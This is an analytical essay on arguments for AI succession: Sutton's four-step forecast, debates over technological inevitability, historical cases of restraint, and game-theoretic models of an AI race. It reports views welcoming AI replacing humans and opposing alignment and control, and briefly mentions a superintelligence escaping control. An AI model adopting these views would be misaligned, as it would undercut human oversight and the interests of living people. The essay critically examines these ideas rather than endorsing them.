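# Prediction, Consent and Inevitability in Arguments for AI Succession

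## The case for welcoming AI successors

AI succession is a possible future in which AI systems, or humans merged with AI, replace present-day humans as the holders of most of the world's power and resources. Some people who work on AI expect this and are resigned to it. Others think it would be good, or that people should help bring it about. This second view is called successionism. Its most eminent scientific advocate is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for founding modern reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

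Sutton gave the argument its most compact form in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript, Patel's *Richard Sutton*, it has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails over all others, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence, meaning intelligence well beyond any human's.
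4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession, "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans", is more or less inevitable. He says the four steps "seem clear and sure to happen".

Sutton's central claim is that researchers will build something more intelligent than humans, and that greater intelligence brings power. Because authority is divided, he argues, nobody could decide for all of humanity to stop, even if people saw succession coming. All four steps of his argument are forecasts or statements of fact, and in none of them does he claim that the outcome would be good. Patel accepted all four immediately, so the rest of the exchange was about what kind of succession it would be and how people should feel about it.

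Sutton allowed that the successors may be augmented humans rather than machines, and that the outcomes may be good, less good or bad. He said that whether people take pride in AI systems as their offspring or are horrified by them feels to him like a choice. He also wanted any change to be voluntary. If his argument succeeds, it establishes that beings more intelligent than present-day humans will hold most of the power, but not who they will be or how they will treat everyone else.

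The argument also doesn't depend on chatbots. Sutton regards large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, as a dead end, and he expects superintelligence to come from agents that keep learning from their own experience. The argument doesn't specify a date either. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*, a report on his May 2025 speech in Edmonton, includes his earlier estimate of a one-in-four chance of something resembling human-level general AI by 2030 and a one-in-two chance by 2040. The following month, he suggested to an audience at the National University of Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades, according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

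### Sutton's advice, 2023 to 2026

Sutton mostly discussed how people should feel with Patel, but two years earlier he had been readier to tell them what to do. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* summarises a session at a University of Toronto conference in June 2023 where Sutton proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI or see themselves as the final or ultimate beings. He found it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves, and suggested that in some settings, though not in a self-driving car, people might treat them more like citizens than tools. He also warned that AI systems that humans keep in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as successors anyway.

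Other parts of the session were milder. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, said that history has virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance. The panellists also agreed that culture and individual decisions can affect the course of technology, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with talk of inevitability.

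A few weeks later Sutton gave a talk called "AI Succession". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted in his newsletter *Import AI 340* (2023) that Sutton did not claim the machines would kill anyone. Sutton expected that humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it managed the transition carefully. The same year, the newsletter Turing Post quoted him as saying that enhanced humans "and then AIs" would be our successors, and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way". He was then describing enhanced humans as a stage on the way to machines, but by the time of the Patel interview he described them as an alternative to machines.

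In 2025 Sutton made it clearer what "not resisting" would mean in practice. BetaKit reported that in Edmonton he objected to calls for "centralized control", among which he named letters asking for a pause in AI development, efforts to align AI systems with people's goals, and limits on the systems' computing power. He thinks fear drives all of these. He would prefer "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he conceded that humans are often bad at cooperating. A government that followed his advice would give up most of the measures it could use to slow or shape succession. In Singapore he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good" for the world, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel three months later about possible bad outcomes.

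His position in 2026 is much the same. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a lecture at UCLA in February, Sutton (2026) wrote that one can view AI as "the inevitable next big step" in the development of the universe, and that in that case people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He again urged his audience to avoid centralised control. He wrote only that AI *can* be viewed this way, but he welcomed it as warmly as he did in 2023, when, as Rifat reported, he called on people to celebrate AI's achievements and welcome the changes it would bring.

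Sutton predicts that researchers will figure out how intelligence works, and much of his own public work that year was engineering toward that goal. In a lecture at MIT in May, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he described a design for agents that set themselves problems and learn from solving them, and admitted that he could not yet show it working at a large scale. In July he left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab with his collaborator Khurram Javed. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that the new company aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

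### Handover, replacement and coexistence

The word "succession" covers both a comfortable retirement for humanity and its extinction. Critics of successionism therefore distinguish two things that humans could lose. The first is control over the future, which human decisions and judgements would no longer determine. The second is their place as the beings whose experiences make the world matter. If humans lost both, none would be left to be happy or miserable, and any remaining value would lie in the lives of machines, if machines have the kind of lives that can have value.

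*Handover* is the form of succession in which humans survive but no longer control the future. Their lives go on, perhaps in great comfort, and still count. *Replacement* is the form in which humans die out and AI systems remain, so humans lose both control and their lives. *Coexistence* is a future in which humans continue alongside a large population of AI systems, regardless of who is in charge. Humans and AI systems might live as equals, which was the picture at the Toronto session. If the AI systems hold nearly all the power instead, that future is also a handover.

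Sutton's four steps lead to handover at most. The last step concerns resources and power, and humans could lose all their power and still survive. Getting from handover to replacement requires a further claim, such as that the new rulers would have no reason to keep humans around. Sutton does not make that claim, and his talk of retirement suggests he does not believe it.

Augmented humans fit these terms less neatly. If everyone merged with AI, it would be odd to say that anyone had handed anything over, and whether humans had died out would depend on whether the merged beings still counted as human. If only some people merged, the rest could face a handover to those who had.

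### Other advocates

The idea predates the current AI boom. The roboticist Hans Moravec titled his 1988 book *Mind Children* to reflect the idea that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring. *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay from the US Social Science Research Council, groups him with the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a writer who imagined robotics and AI bringing about a paradise after a period of upheaval.

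Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the most active organiser of the movement today. He uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. He argues that the universe may contain nothing rarer or more valuable than consciousness, by which he means being able to have experiences and to matter morally, and that humanity carries it at present. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences better than any that humans can imagine, he thinks humans should let it. He also runs a series of interviews on the subject. Sutton was the guest on the second episode, *Richard Sutton*, which Faggella subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".

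In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on worthy successors at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that advise on US government policy. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a large AI company was content for humans not to survive at all, because AI systems have learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was probably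 in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Samuel also traces the view through better-known figures. In 2015 Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism in 2022, has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

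It is hard to tell how many people in the industry agree. Samuel holds that successionism is no longer a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. The evidence is a list of prominent sympathisers and the guest list of one private meeting, and Carson's case shows that a guest need not share the host's opinion. Jan Kulveit, a critic, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that successionism is one of several ways people who build AI can ease the tension between their work and its dangers. He thinks it is less common than telling oneself that the risk is small, or that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first. Even if Kulveit's explanation is correct, it does not refute the arguments for successionism, since people can come to a true belief because it comforts them.

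Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, objects to the label "AI successionism". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that journalists who use it, Samuel among them, give readers the impression that successionists are the only people in the industry who want something else to supersede the human species. In Torres's usage, successionists want autonomous AI systems to displace humans as an invasive species displaces an island's animals. Others reject that and want posthumans who are transformed versions of ourselves, with enhanced bodies or minds that run on computers. Torres's examples of this second group include Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might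 help humanity transcend its physical limits.

Some advocates of creating posthumans say that ordinary humans could continue to live alongside them. Torres calls this the "coexistence view", in contrast to the "replacement view", and finds it totally implausible, arguing that ordinary humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans wanted for themselves.

Torres is right that there are two routes to a world that present-day humans no longer run, which is a good reason to count humans who merge with machines among the possible successors, as Sutton does. Torres's charge that people who accept the creation of posthumans also favour extinction is weaker. Torres allows that a person can in theory accept posthumans and reject the replacement of humanity, and concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out. The charge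 rests on Torres's prediction that ordinary humans would not last long in a posthuman world. Someone who doubts that prediction may be naive, but that does not mean they want it to come true.

### Forecast, evaluation and advice

Successionists invite confusion between what people expect and what they want when they run three claims together. They forecast that succession will happen, judge that it would be good, and advise people to help it along, or at least not resist it. Sutton makes all three claims, but his four steps are an argument for the forecast only.

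Many people expect AI succession without welcoming it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of one of the big AI labs who thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence and that humans will permanently lose power to an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He told her that this was not the outcome he preferred, but that it was much better than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies.

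OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a November 2026 essay whose author does not speak for the company, identifies ordinary competition as the cause of AI succession. If human managers only slow a business down, its owners have a strong incentive to give up human control, and if this happens across the economy, humans lose their primacy over commerce and increasingly over politics. The author thinks humans might gain enormously from such a world, or might just become less and less able to shape it. He reports that this expectation is common in technology circles and declines to call it a positive vision.

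The claims are separable in other ways too. Faggella's project makes most sense if a worthy successor is not guaranteed, because then somebody has to work out what would make one worthy and try to build it. Clark took Sutton to belong to the school that thinks people might as well get along with AI because it is inevitable, and someone could give that advice without thinking AI's arrival would be good. A person might also believe that a world of flourishing machines would be better than the present one but that nobody has the right to impose it on the humans alive now.

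Critics raise three objections to the case as a whole. The first is that it treats evidence that succession will happen as evidence that it would be good. The second is that it ignores the consent and interests of living people, who stand to lose control over their future in a handover and possibly their lives in a replacement. The third is that if enough people believe succession is inevitable, they may stop trying to prevent it and so help make it happen.

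## Whether succession is inevitable

Sutton told Patel that succession is "sort of inevitable". How much he was claiming depends on what he meant by the word, which has at least four meanings in this debate:

- Succession will happen whatever anyone does. This is fatalism. A solar eclipse is inevitable in this sense, because nothing people do has any bearing on it.
- Succession will happen given how people will in fact choose. They could prevent it, but they won't.
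- Succession will happen unless states coordinate to stop it.
- Succession will happen eventually, at some date that nobody specifies.

A forecast that people will choose to build their successors doesn't mean they are unable to choose otherwise. Similarly, someone can be certain that a friend will never give up smoking and still think the friend could. The claim that succession will happen unless states coordinate is weaker, since it amounts to a forecast of succession only when combined with the claim that states will fail to coordinate.

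None of Sutton's four steps supports fatalism, because succession still depends on researchers doing the research and everyone else letting them continue. His first step, that humanity has no unified point of view, would be irrelevant if succession were coming whatever anyone did. It matters only because a united humanity could stop the research.

### Where each of Sutton's steps is weakest

Sutton's first step is true, but an agreement not to build one technology requires far less than a united humanity. Governments that agreed on very little else have signed treaties against biological weapons and nuclear tests. So the first step supports the claim that succession will happen unless states coordinate. To forecast what people will choose, Sutton would also have to show that states will fail to coordinate. The first step also describes the present, and an argument about what eventually happens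 requires it to stay true until succession happens.

Sutton's second step is that researchers will figure out how intelligence works. It is reasonable to expect this eventually, as long as somebody pays for the research and nobody forbids it. Sutton expects people to understand the minds they design, but his conclusion may not require that. Engineers already build AI systems they understand poorly, and a superintelligence that nobody understood could also gain power.

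The third step, that researchers will not stop at human-level intelligence, is a claim about choices, and Sutton gave Patel no argument for it. The obvious argument is that competition would keep researchers going, since anyone who stopped would expect a rival to carry on. This argument makes the third step depend on the first, because the rivals could in principle agree to stop together.

His fourth step, that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power, is the weakest. Among humans, power also depends on office, property and allies. Sutton told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and he presumably doesn't attribute this to lower intelligence. A defender can fairly reply that differences between humans are tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence, and that human dominance over other animals is a better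 comparison. But people will design the first superintelligent systems and try to decide what those systems want and may do, whereas other animals had no say in what humans would be like. The fourth step holds only if these people fail to keep control or choose to give it up.

Sutton treats all four steps as certain. If each instead had a 90% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Succession might also come about in some way that the four steps leave out, so its overall probability could be higher than the 66% that they support.

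### What "eventually" amounts to

Sutton's words "eventually" and "over time" best fit the last of the four meanings. That meaning commits him to little, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose that in every year in which succession has not yet begun, there is the same chance *h* that it begins. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years without it is (1 − *h*)^*T*. The chance that succession begins within *T* years is therefore

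1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

| Yearly chance that succession begins | Within 50 years | Within 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% |
| 2%, halving every decade | 32% | 33% |

If the yearly chance of succession is constant, succession becomes almost certain given enough time, however small that chance is. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 0.5% can therefore agree that succession is eventually inevitable and still think that most people alive today will probably not live to see it. The long-run chance is also a poor measure of what policy could achieve. Measures that cut the yearly chance from 2% to 1% would barely change the chance of succession within 500 years, but they would lower the chance within 50 years from 64% to 39% and double the average wait from 50 years to 100.

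In the last row of the table, however, the yearly chance starts at 2% and halves every decade, so the total chance of succession never passes about a third, even over infinite time. The claim that succession will happen eventually therefore requires a yearly chance that either doesn't shrink or shrinks so slowly that the yearly chances add up without limit. Dividing 2% by the number of the year (2%, then 1%, then 0.67%) would be slow enough, though succession would then take hundreds of trillions of years to become more likely than not.

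Nobody has measured *h*, and it could rise or fall. In a 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, who leads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gave one reason it might rise. He thinks AI breakthroughs have to wait until computing power is cheap enough, and then become hard to avoid because any PhD student can afford to experiment. A treaty that states learned to monitor and came to trust could make *h* fall. Someone who thinks *h* is equally likely to stay at 2% or to start at 2% and keep halving should put the long-run chance of succession at about two-thirds.

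Something else, such as a disaster that permanently ended advanced technology, might also happen first. If the chance each year were 0.5% for succession and 0.1% for such a disaster, succession would come first only about five times in six.

### The Mechanize essay

Sutton does not explain why people couldn't keep the yearly chance low. *The future of AI is already written* (2025) is the fullest recent attempt to explain this. It is by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, and argue that banning some technologies and promoting others can put barriers in its way but can't stop the water from reaching the bottom.

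Barnett and colleagues' first piece of evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that the world now uses to smelt aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. In a more recent example, Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

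This is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. It is much weaker evidence that societies cannot refuse a technology, because nobody in these cases was trying to refuse one. Barnett and colleagues also take their examples from technologies that did arrive, so the examples cannot show how many feasible technologies never did.

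Barnett and colleagues' second piece of evidence is that isolated civilisations converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities on rectangular grids, the concept of zero, currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and compare this with the evolution of very similar eyes in vertebrates and octopuses.

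Critics often answer such arguments by pointing to technologies that people have restrained, and Barnett and colleagues discuss two of them. They say that limiting nuclear power was easy because coal, oil and gas do much the same job for a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test because nothing else can replace them, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. They concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but argue that a country that took it up would wait decades, perhaps centuries, for any serious advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that people can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, but cannot forgo it.

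They think AI is such a technology, because machines could in principle do any task, and a country that declined to use them would fall far behind. They also argue that AI systems that replace workers will outcompete those that only assist them, because a cleaner with better tools still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

The essay is about the full automation of labour, which is not the same as succession. It does not predict human extinction, and it expects automation to produce cures that greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. If machines did every job but humans still owned them, taxed their output and decided what they were for, there would be no handover. Automation could make a handover more likely, though. In the reply *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a self-described technological determinist, worries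 that if governments no longer depended on their citizens' work, citizens would have to rely on the kindness of their rulers. But getting from automation to a handover still requires something like Sutton's fourth step.

### Drago's reply

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago answers Barnett and colleagues claim by claim. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether to save or damn them. Both sides have a commercial interest in the argument. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded a company that builds AI models for individual users.

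Drago's best historical example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that separate civilisations arrived at. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. The Maya built a road more than sixty miles long but had no carts to run on it. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs instead of using them to pull carts. He adds that after the ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, nobody made anything as complex for well over a thousand years, and that the recipe for Roman concrete was lost for nearly two thousand years.

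These examples refute the essay's boldest claim, that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever choices it makes. They weaken the narrower claim about overwhelming advantages much less. Mesoamerican societies managed without carts while their neighbours also had none, and that isolation ended when the Spanish arrived. Gaps of a thousand years are also compatible with "eventually", though they are evidence against the view that invention always follows quickly once it becomes possible.

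Drago's second example, renewable energy, shows that whether a technology has a good substitute can depend on what people choose to fund. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, he argues, but governments and investors funded wind and solar power until they could compete on cost. The example therefore does more than confirm what Barnett and colleagues already accept, that people can restrain a technology when there is a good substitute. Drago hopes that AI systems that assist workers could become a substitute for systems that replace them.

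That hope is much less secure than the example of solar power. A solar panel only has to produce electricity as cheaply as a coal plant does, while a human with an AI assistant would have to keep up with an AI system that doesn't wait for a human. Drago has no real answer to the example of the thousand robots. He concedes that assisted humans might not stay competitive at every task forever, and that he cannot guarantee his approach will work.

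He also accuses Barnett and colleagues of making their position unfalsifiable. If a society adopts a technology, they can say its advantages were decisive, and if it doesn't, they can say the advantages weren't decisive or that not enough time has passed. This is a fair description of how they treat cloning, where they offer no evidence for their estimate of how long the benefits would take. But their claim could be tested if they said in advance which technologies offer a quick and overwhelming advantage, and how long a country could hold out against one. If several countries then held out for longer, the claim would be false. Without a time limit, its defenders could always say that more time was needed.

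Keller accepts more of the determinist picture than Drago does but still rejects its practical conclusion. In response to the image of the stream, he points out that much of the world's water is not at the bottom of the ocean. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen for more than a million years. He also argues that the route matters even when the destination is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while Indian independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Barnett and colleagues admit that bans can delay AI, and if Keller is right that the route matters, this admission is much more significant than they suggest.

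### Competition and technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society as it does so. Historians and sociologists were arguing about it long before the current AI boom. Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject, described the dispute to 80,000 Hours. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force with a kind of autonomy. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about. They found people with competing ideas and interests, and many dead ends, and concluded that nobody could have known in advance what a bicycle would look like. Scholars came to use "technological determinist" as a label for their opponents.

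Outside universities, people still usually talk about AI in determinist terms. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) reports that most specialists think societies shape their technologies, but that almost every influential American who speaks about AI, including Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientists who know it best, presents it as in some basic way out of control.

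Dafoe thinks both schools are right about what they study. Researchers who look at individual decisions see people making choices, while those who look at centuries find patterns that no one chose. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom have learned how wind and thrown stones make waves, while another has noticed that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead. The first group would be wrong to dismiss the tides just because they can't see what causes them.

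He himself attributes the long-run patterns to military and economic competition. A new technology only opens a door, he says, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups can ignore an invention, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to the group that did. Most of this happens without fighting, because people anticipate the threat and act on it.

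Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, gathered gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe says the country lost the technology, though hunters and farmers continued to use some firearms. In 1853 the American Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island.

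Japan gave up guns for two hundred years, and a comparable delay to succession would matter enormously to everyone alive today. But Japan did so alone, and its restraint lasted until a country that had kept its guns arrived with better ones. If every other power had also given them up, nobody could have forced Japan to change. Dafoe's theory therefore supports the claim that succession will happen unless states coordinate, but it doesn't support fatalism. He told 80,000 Hours that if humanity could coordinate globally, it could use AI only as far as was safe, even without fully solving the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

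The pressure to compete also varies. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly their leaders feel the need to do so. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Countries would have more room for restraint in a less hostile world.

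Competition also need not lead to succession. It rewards groups that gain an advantage from a technology, and a group gains nothing from an AI system that takes power away from it. Competing groups therefore have reason to get as much as possible out of AI while keeping control of it. Competition pushes them towards a handover only if keeping control puts them at a large disadvantage, as in the scenario that the OpenAI essay describes. If human oversight put them at little disadvantage, competition could lead to powerful AI everywhere without a handover.

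### Technologies that people held back

Technological restraint has a longer history than determinists usually acknowledge. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, even though many at the time thought they were inevitable. Its author, Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more investigation.

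Some apparent cases of technological restraint probably aren't restraint, because a technology can also fail by not being good enough. Early electric cars, for example, may have failed because of their batteries. Dafoe suspects people often overstate how easily history could have taken another technological path.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It covers only cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harms to others. The research group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises its case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate, for example to cool the planet) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a treatment or vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*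 puts the value of geoengineering at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

These cases show that a big incentive is not always enough. They are less useful against Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim, because few of them offered anyone a quick and overwhelming advantage over rivals. A country that cooled the planet would share most of the benefit with everyone else and get the blame if something went wrong, while a company with a better AI system can start making money from it immediately. The closest precedent from research itself may be from the 1970s, when biologists successfully paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They meant the pause to be temporary, and later resumed the experiments under safety rules.

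Nuclear weapons are the hardest test, as Barnett and colleagues say, but the results are more mixed than they suggest. About eighty years after the first bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons. Many others could have built them but did not, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. Treaties, pressure from allies and protection by other countries' nuclear weapons kept the number down, so states can restrain even a technology that offers a decisive military advantage.

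But they only limited how many countries have the bomb. A similar limit might not prevent succession, because a single superintelligence that escaped its builders' control could be enough to bring it about, wherever it was built. An agreement to prevent succession would have to cover everyone capable of building such a system, and that group will keep growing if Dafoe is right about cheap computing power.

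## How calling succession inevitable could help bring it about

An agreement to hold back from building superintelligence would depend on what its members expected of one another. A government that thinks its rivals will build it anyway has little reason to sign, and a researcher who thinks others will build it anyway has little reason to turn down a job at an AI company. Critics of successionism therefore object to the effects of the claim that succession is inevitable, as well as to the reasoning behind it.

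### Merton's bank

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named the general pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. A self-fulfilling prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" that changes how people behave, and their new behaviour makes the false belief true. His example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound but, like any bank, doesn't keep enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. When a rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The queue alarms more depositors, and the bank fails within two days.

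Merton pointed out that this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In an example much closer to the debate about AI, he described the representatives of two nations who believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both build up their arms, and the expectation of war eventually helps cause one. Anyone who predicted the war can then cite it as proof that they were right.

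A prediction works like this only if people believe it, their belief changes what they do, and their actions make the predicted outcome more likely. The prediction doesn't have to start out false, although Merton's definition requires that. Suppose the chance of a handover is 50%, and talk of inevitability raises it to 60%. Nobody could say afterwards that the talk caused the handover, but anyone who wanted to avoid a handover would still have good reason to object to the talk.

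In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if the outcome would have been different had people believed something else, and if at least some of the people involved wrongly think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI company that says it is racing only because its rivals are racing resembles the drivers, because it knows that its behaviour depends on its rivals' behaviour and that everyone could in principle switch together. A company that says nobody can stop the technology, when its own work is part of what makes that true, is more like Merton's depositors, who believed their bank was failing and made it fail by withdrawing their money.

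Real banks have been less vulnerable to runs than those in Merton's story. Biggs reports that runs in the United States forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but finds little evidence that they often made solvent banks fail. Even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting for Merton's story, the banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived. Sound banks survived because their large depositors, who knew more about their finances, kept their confidence.

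Biggs also describes an experiment in which researchers reversed a music website's popularity rankings halfway through, so that users thought the least downloaded songs were the most popular. Downloads of the "worst" songs rose and downloads of the "best" ones fell, but over time the very best songs recovered. A determinist could similarly argue that false beliefs may change the course of AI development for a while, but that the underlying incentives will determine the outcome. Whether that is right depends on how much people's expectations shape those incentives.

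### A game between two developers

A simple game shows when expectations decide the outcome. Two AI developers each choose whether to restrain themselves or race towards superintelligence. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a developer, by that developer's own standards.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game: each developer prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race. Let *p* be the chance, in one developer's estimate, that the other will restrain itself. Its expected payoffs are

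restraining: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is slightly more likely than not to hold back should still race, because it loses 1 point by racing when the rival holds back but 2 points by holding back when the rival races. Biggs explains bank runs the same way. Withdrawing savings from a sound bank costs a depositor very little, and leaving them in a failing one can cost everything, so it makes sense to act on a rumour.

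Suppose each developer thinks there is a 75% chance that the other will hold back. Holding back has an expected value of 3 and racing 2.75, so both hold back and each gets 4. Then a respected scientist persuades them that the race is inevitable, and each lowers its estimate to 60%. Holding back now has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.6, so both race and each gets 2. Each sees the other racing and concludes that the scientist was right.

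The forecast has this effect only because it moves the developers across the threshold. If their confidence that others would hold back had dropped from 95% to 80%, they would still have held back themselves, and if it had started at 40%, they would already have been racing. Restraint is also more fragile when there are more developers. If a developer has five rivals who decide independently, and one racer is enough to spoil restraint, it needs to be about 92% confident that each rival will hold back.

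Beliefs about what the other developer will do stop affecting the choice if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back whatever *p* is, so each developer races even if it is certain that the other will hold back. Both would still be better off if both held back, but more optimistic expectations won't lead either to do so. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if AI developers are in it, an inevitability forecast can't make their race any worse.

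Calling succession inevitable could still do damage one step earlier, because governments can change the payoffs. A treaty that penalized any racer 1.5 points would reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3.5 and the payoff for racing together to 0.5, which would make this an assurance game again, with a threshold of 1/2. But governments will negotiate such a treaty only if they think it could work, and they won't think so if they believe succession is inevitable.

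There is little evidence about which game real developers are in. Developers in an assurance game also race when they expect their rivals to, so the fact that they are racing doesn't settle it. We would need to know what they would do if they were confident that everyone else would stop. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and help it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level general AI first. That sounds like a player in an assurance game, but a developer gives up nothing by making such a promise until it has to keep it. Barnett and colleagues, by contrast, argue that any nation that declines to adopt advanced AI will quickly fall far behind, which implies a large reward for racing while others stop.

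The payoffs also depend on what a developer expects to win. If it expects superintelligence to take power from whoever builds it, it has nothing to gain from being first, but if it expects to keep control, being first might be worth almost anything. Developers who disagree about this could therefore face different payoffs, and one that always prefers to race is enough to start a race. The others will expect it to race, and they will then get 2 by racing and 0 by holding back.

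### Recruits, investors and regulators

Outside the game, claims of inevitability are used most visibly in recruitment. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago asks why anyone would need to recruit for something that will happen anyway, and answers that AI companies are desperately short of talent. He cites Meta's offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher, who turned it down and reportedly accepted only after Meta added half a billion more. If so few people can push the field forward, persuading them that the outcome is already fixed matters a great deal. Drago finds the same pattern in Karl Marx, who called the workers' revolution a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet to start it, and in John Calvin, who preached constantly to people whose fate he thought God had already decided.

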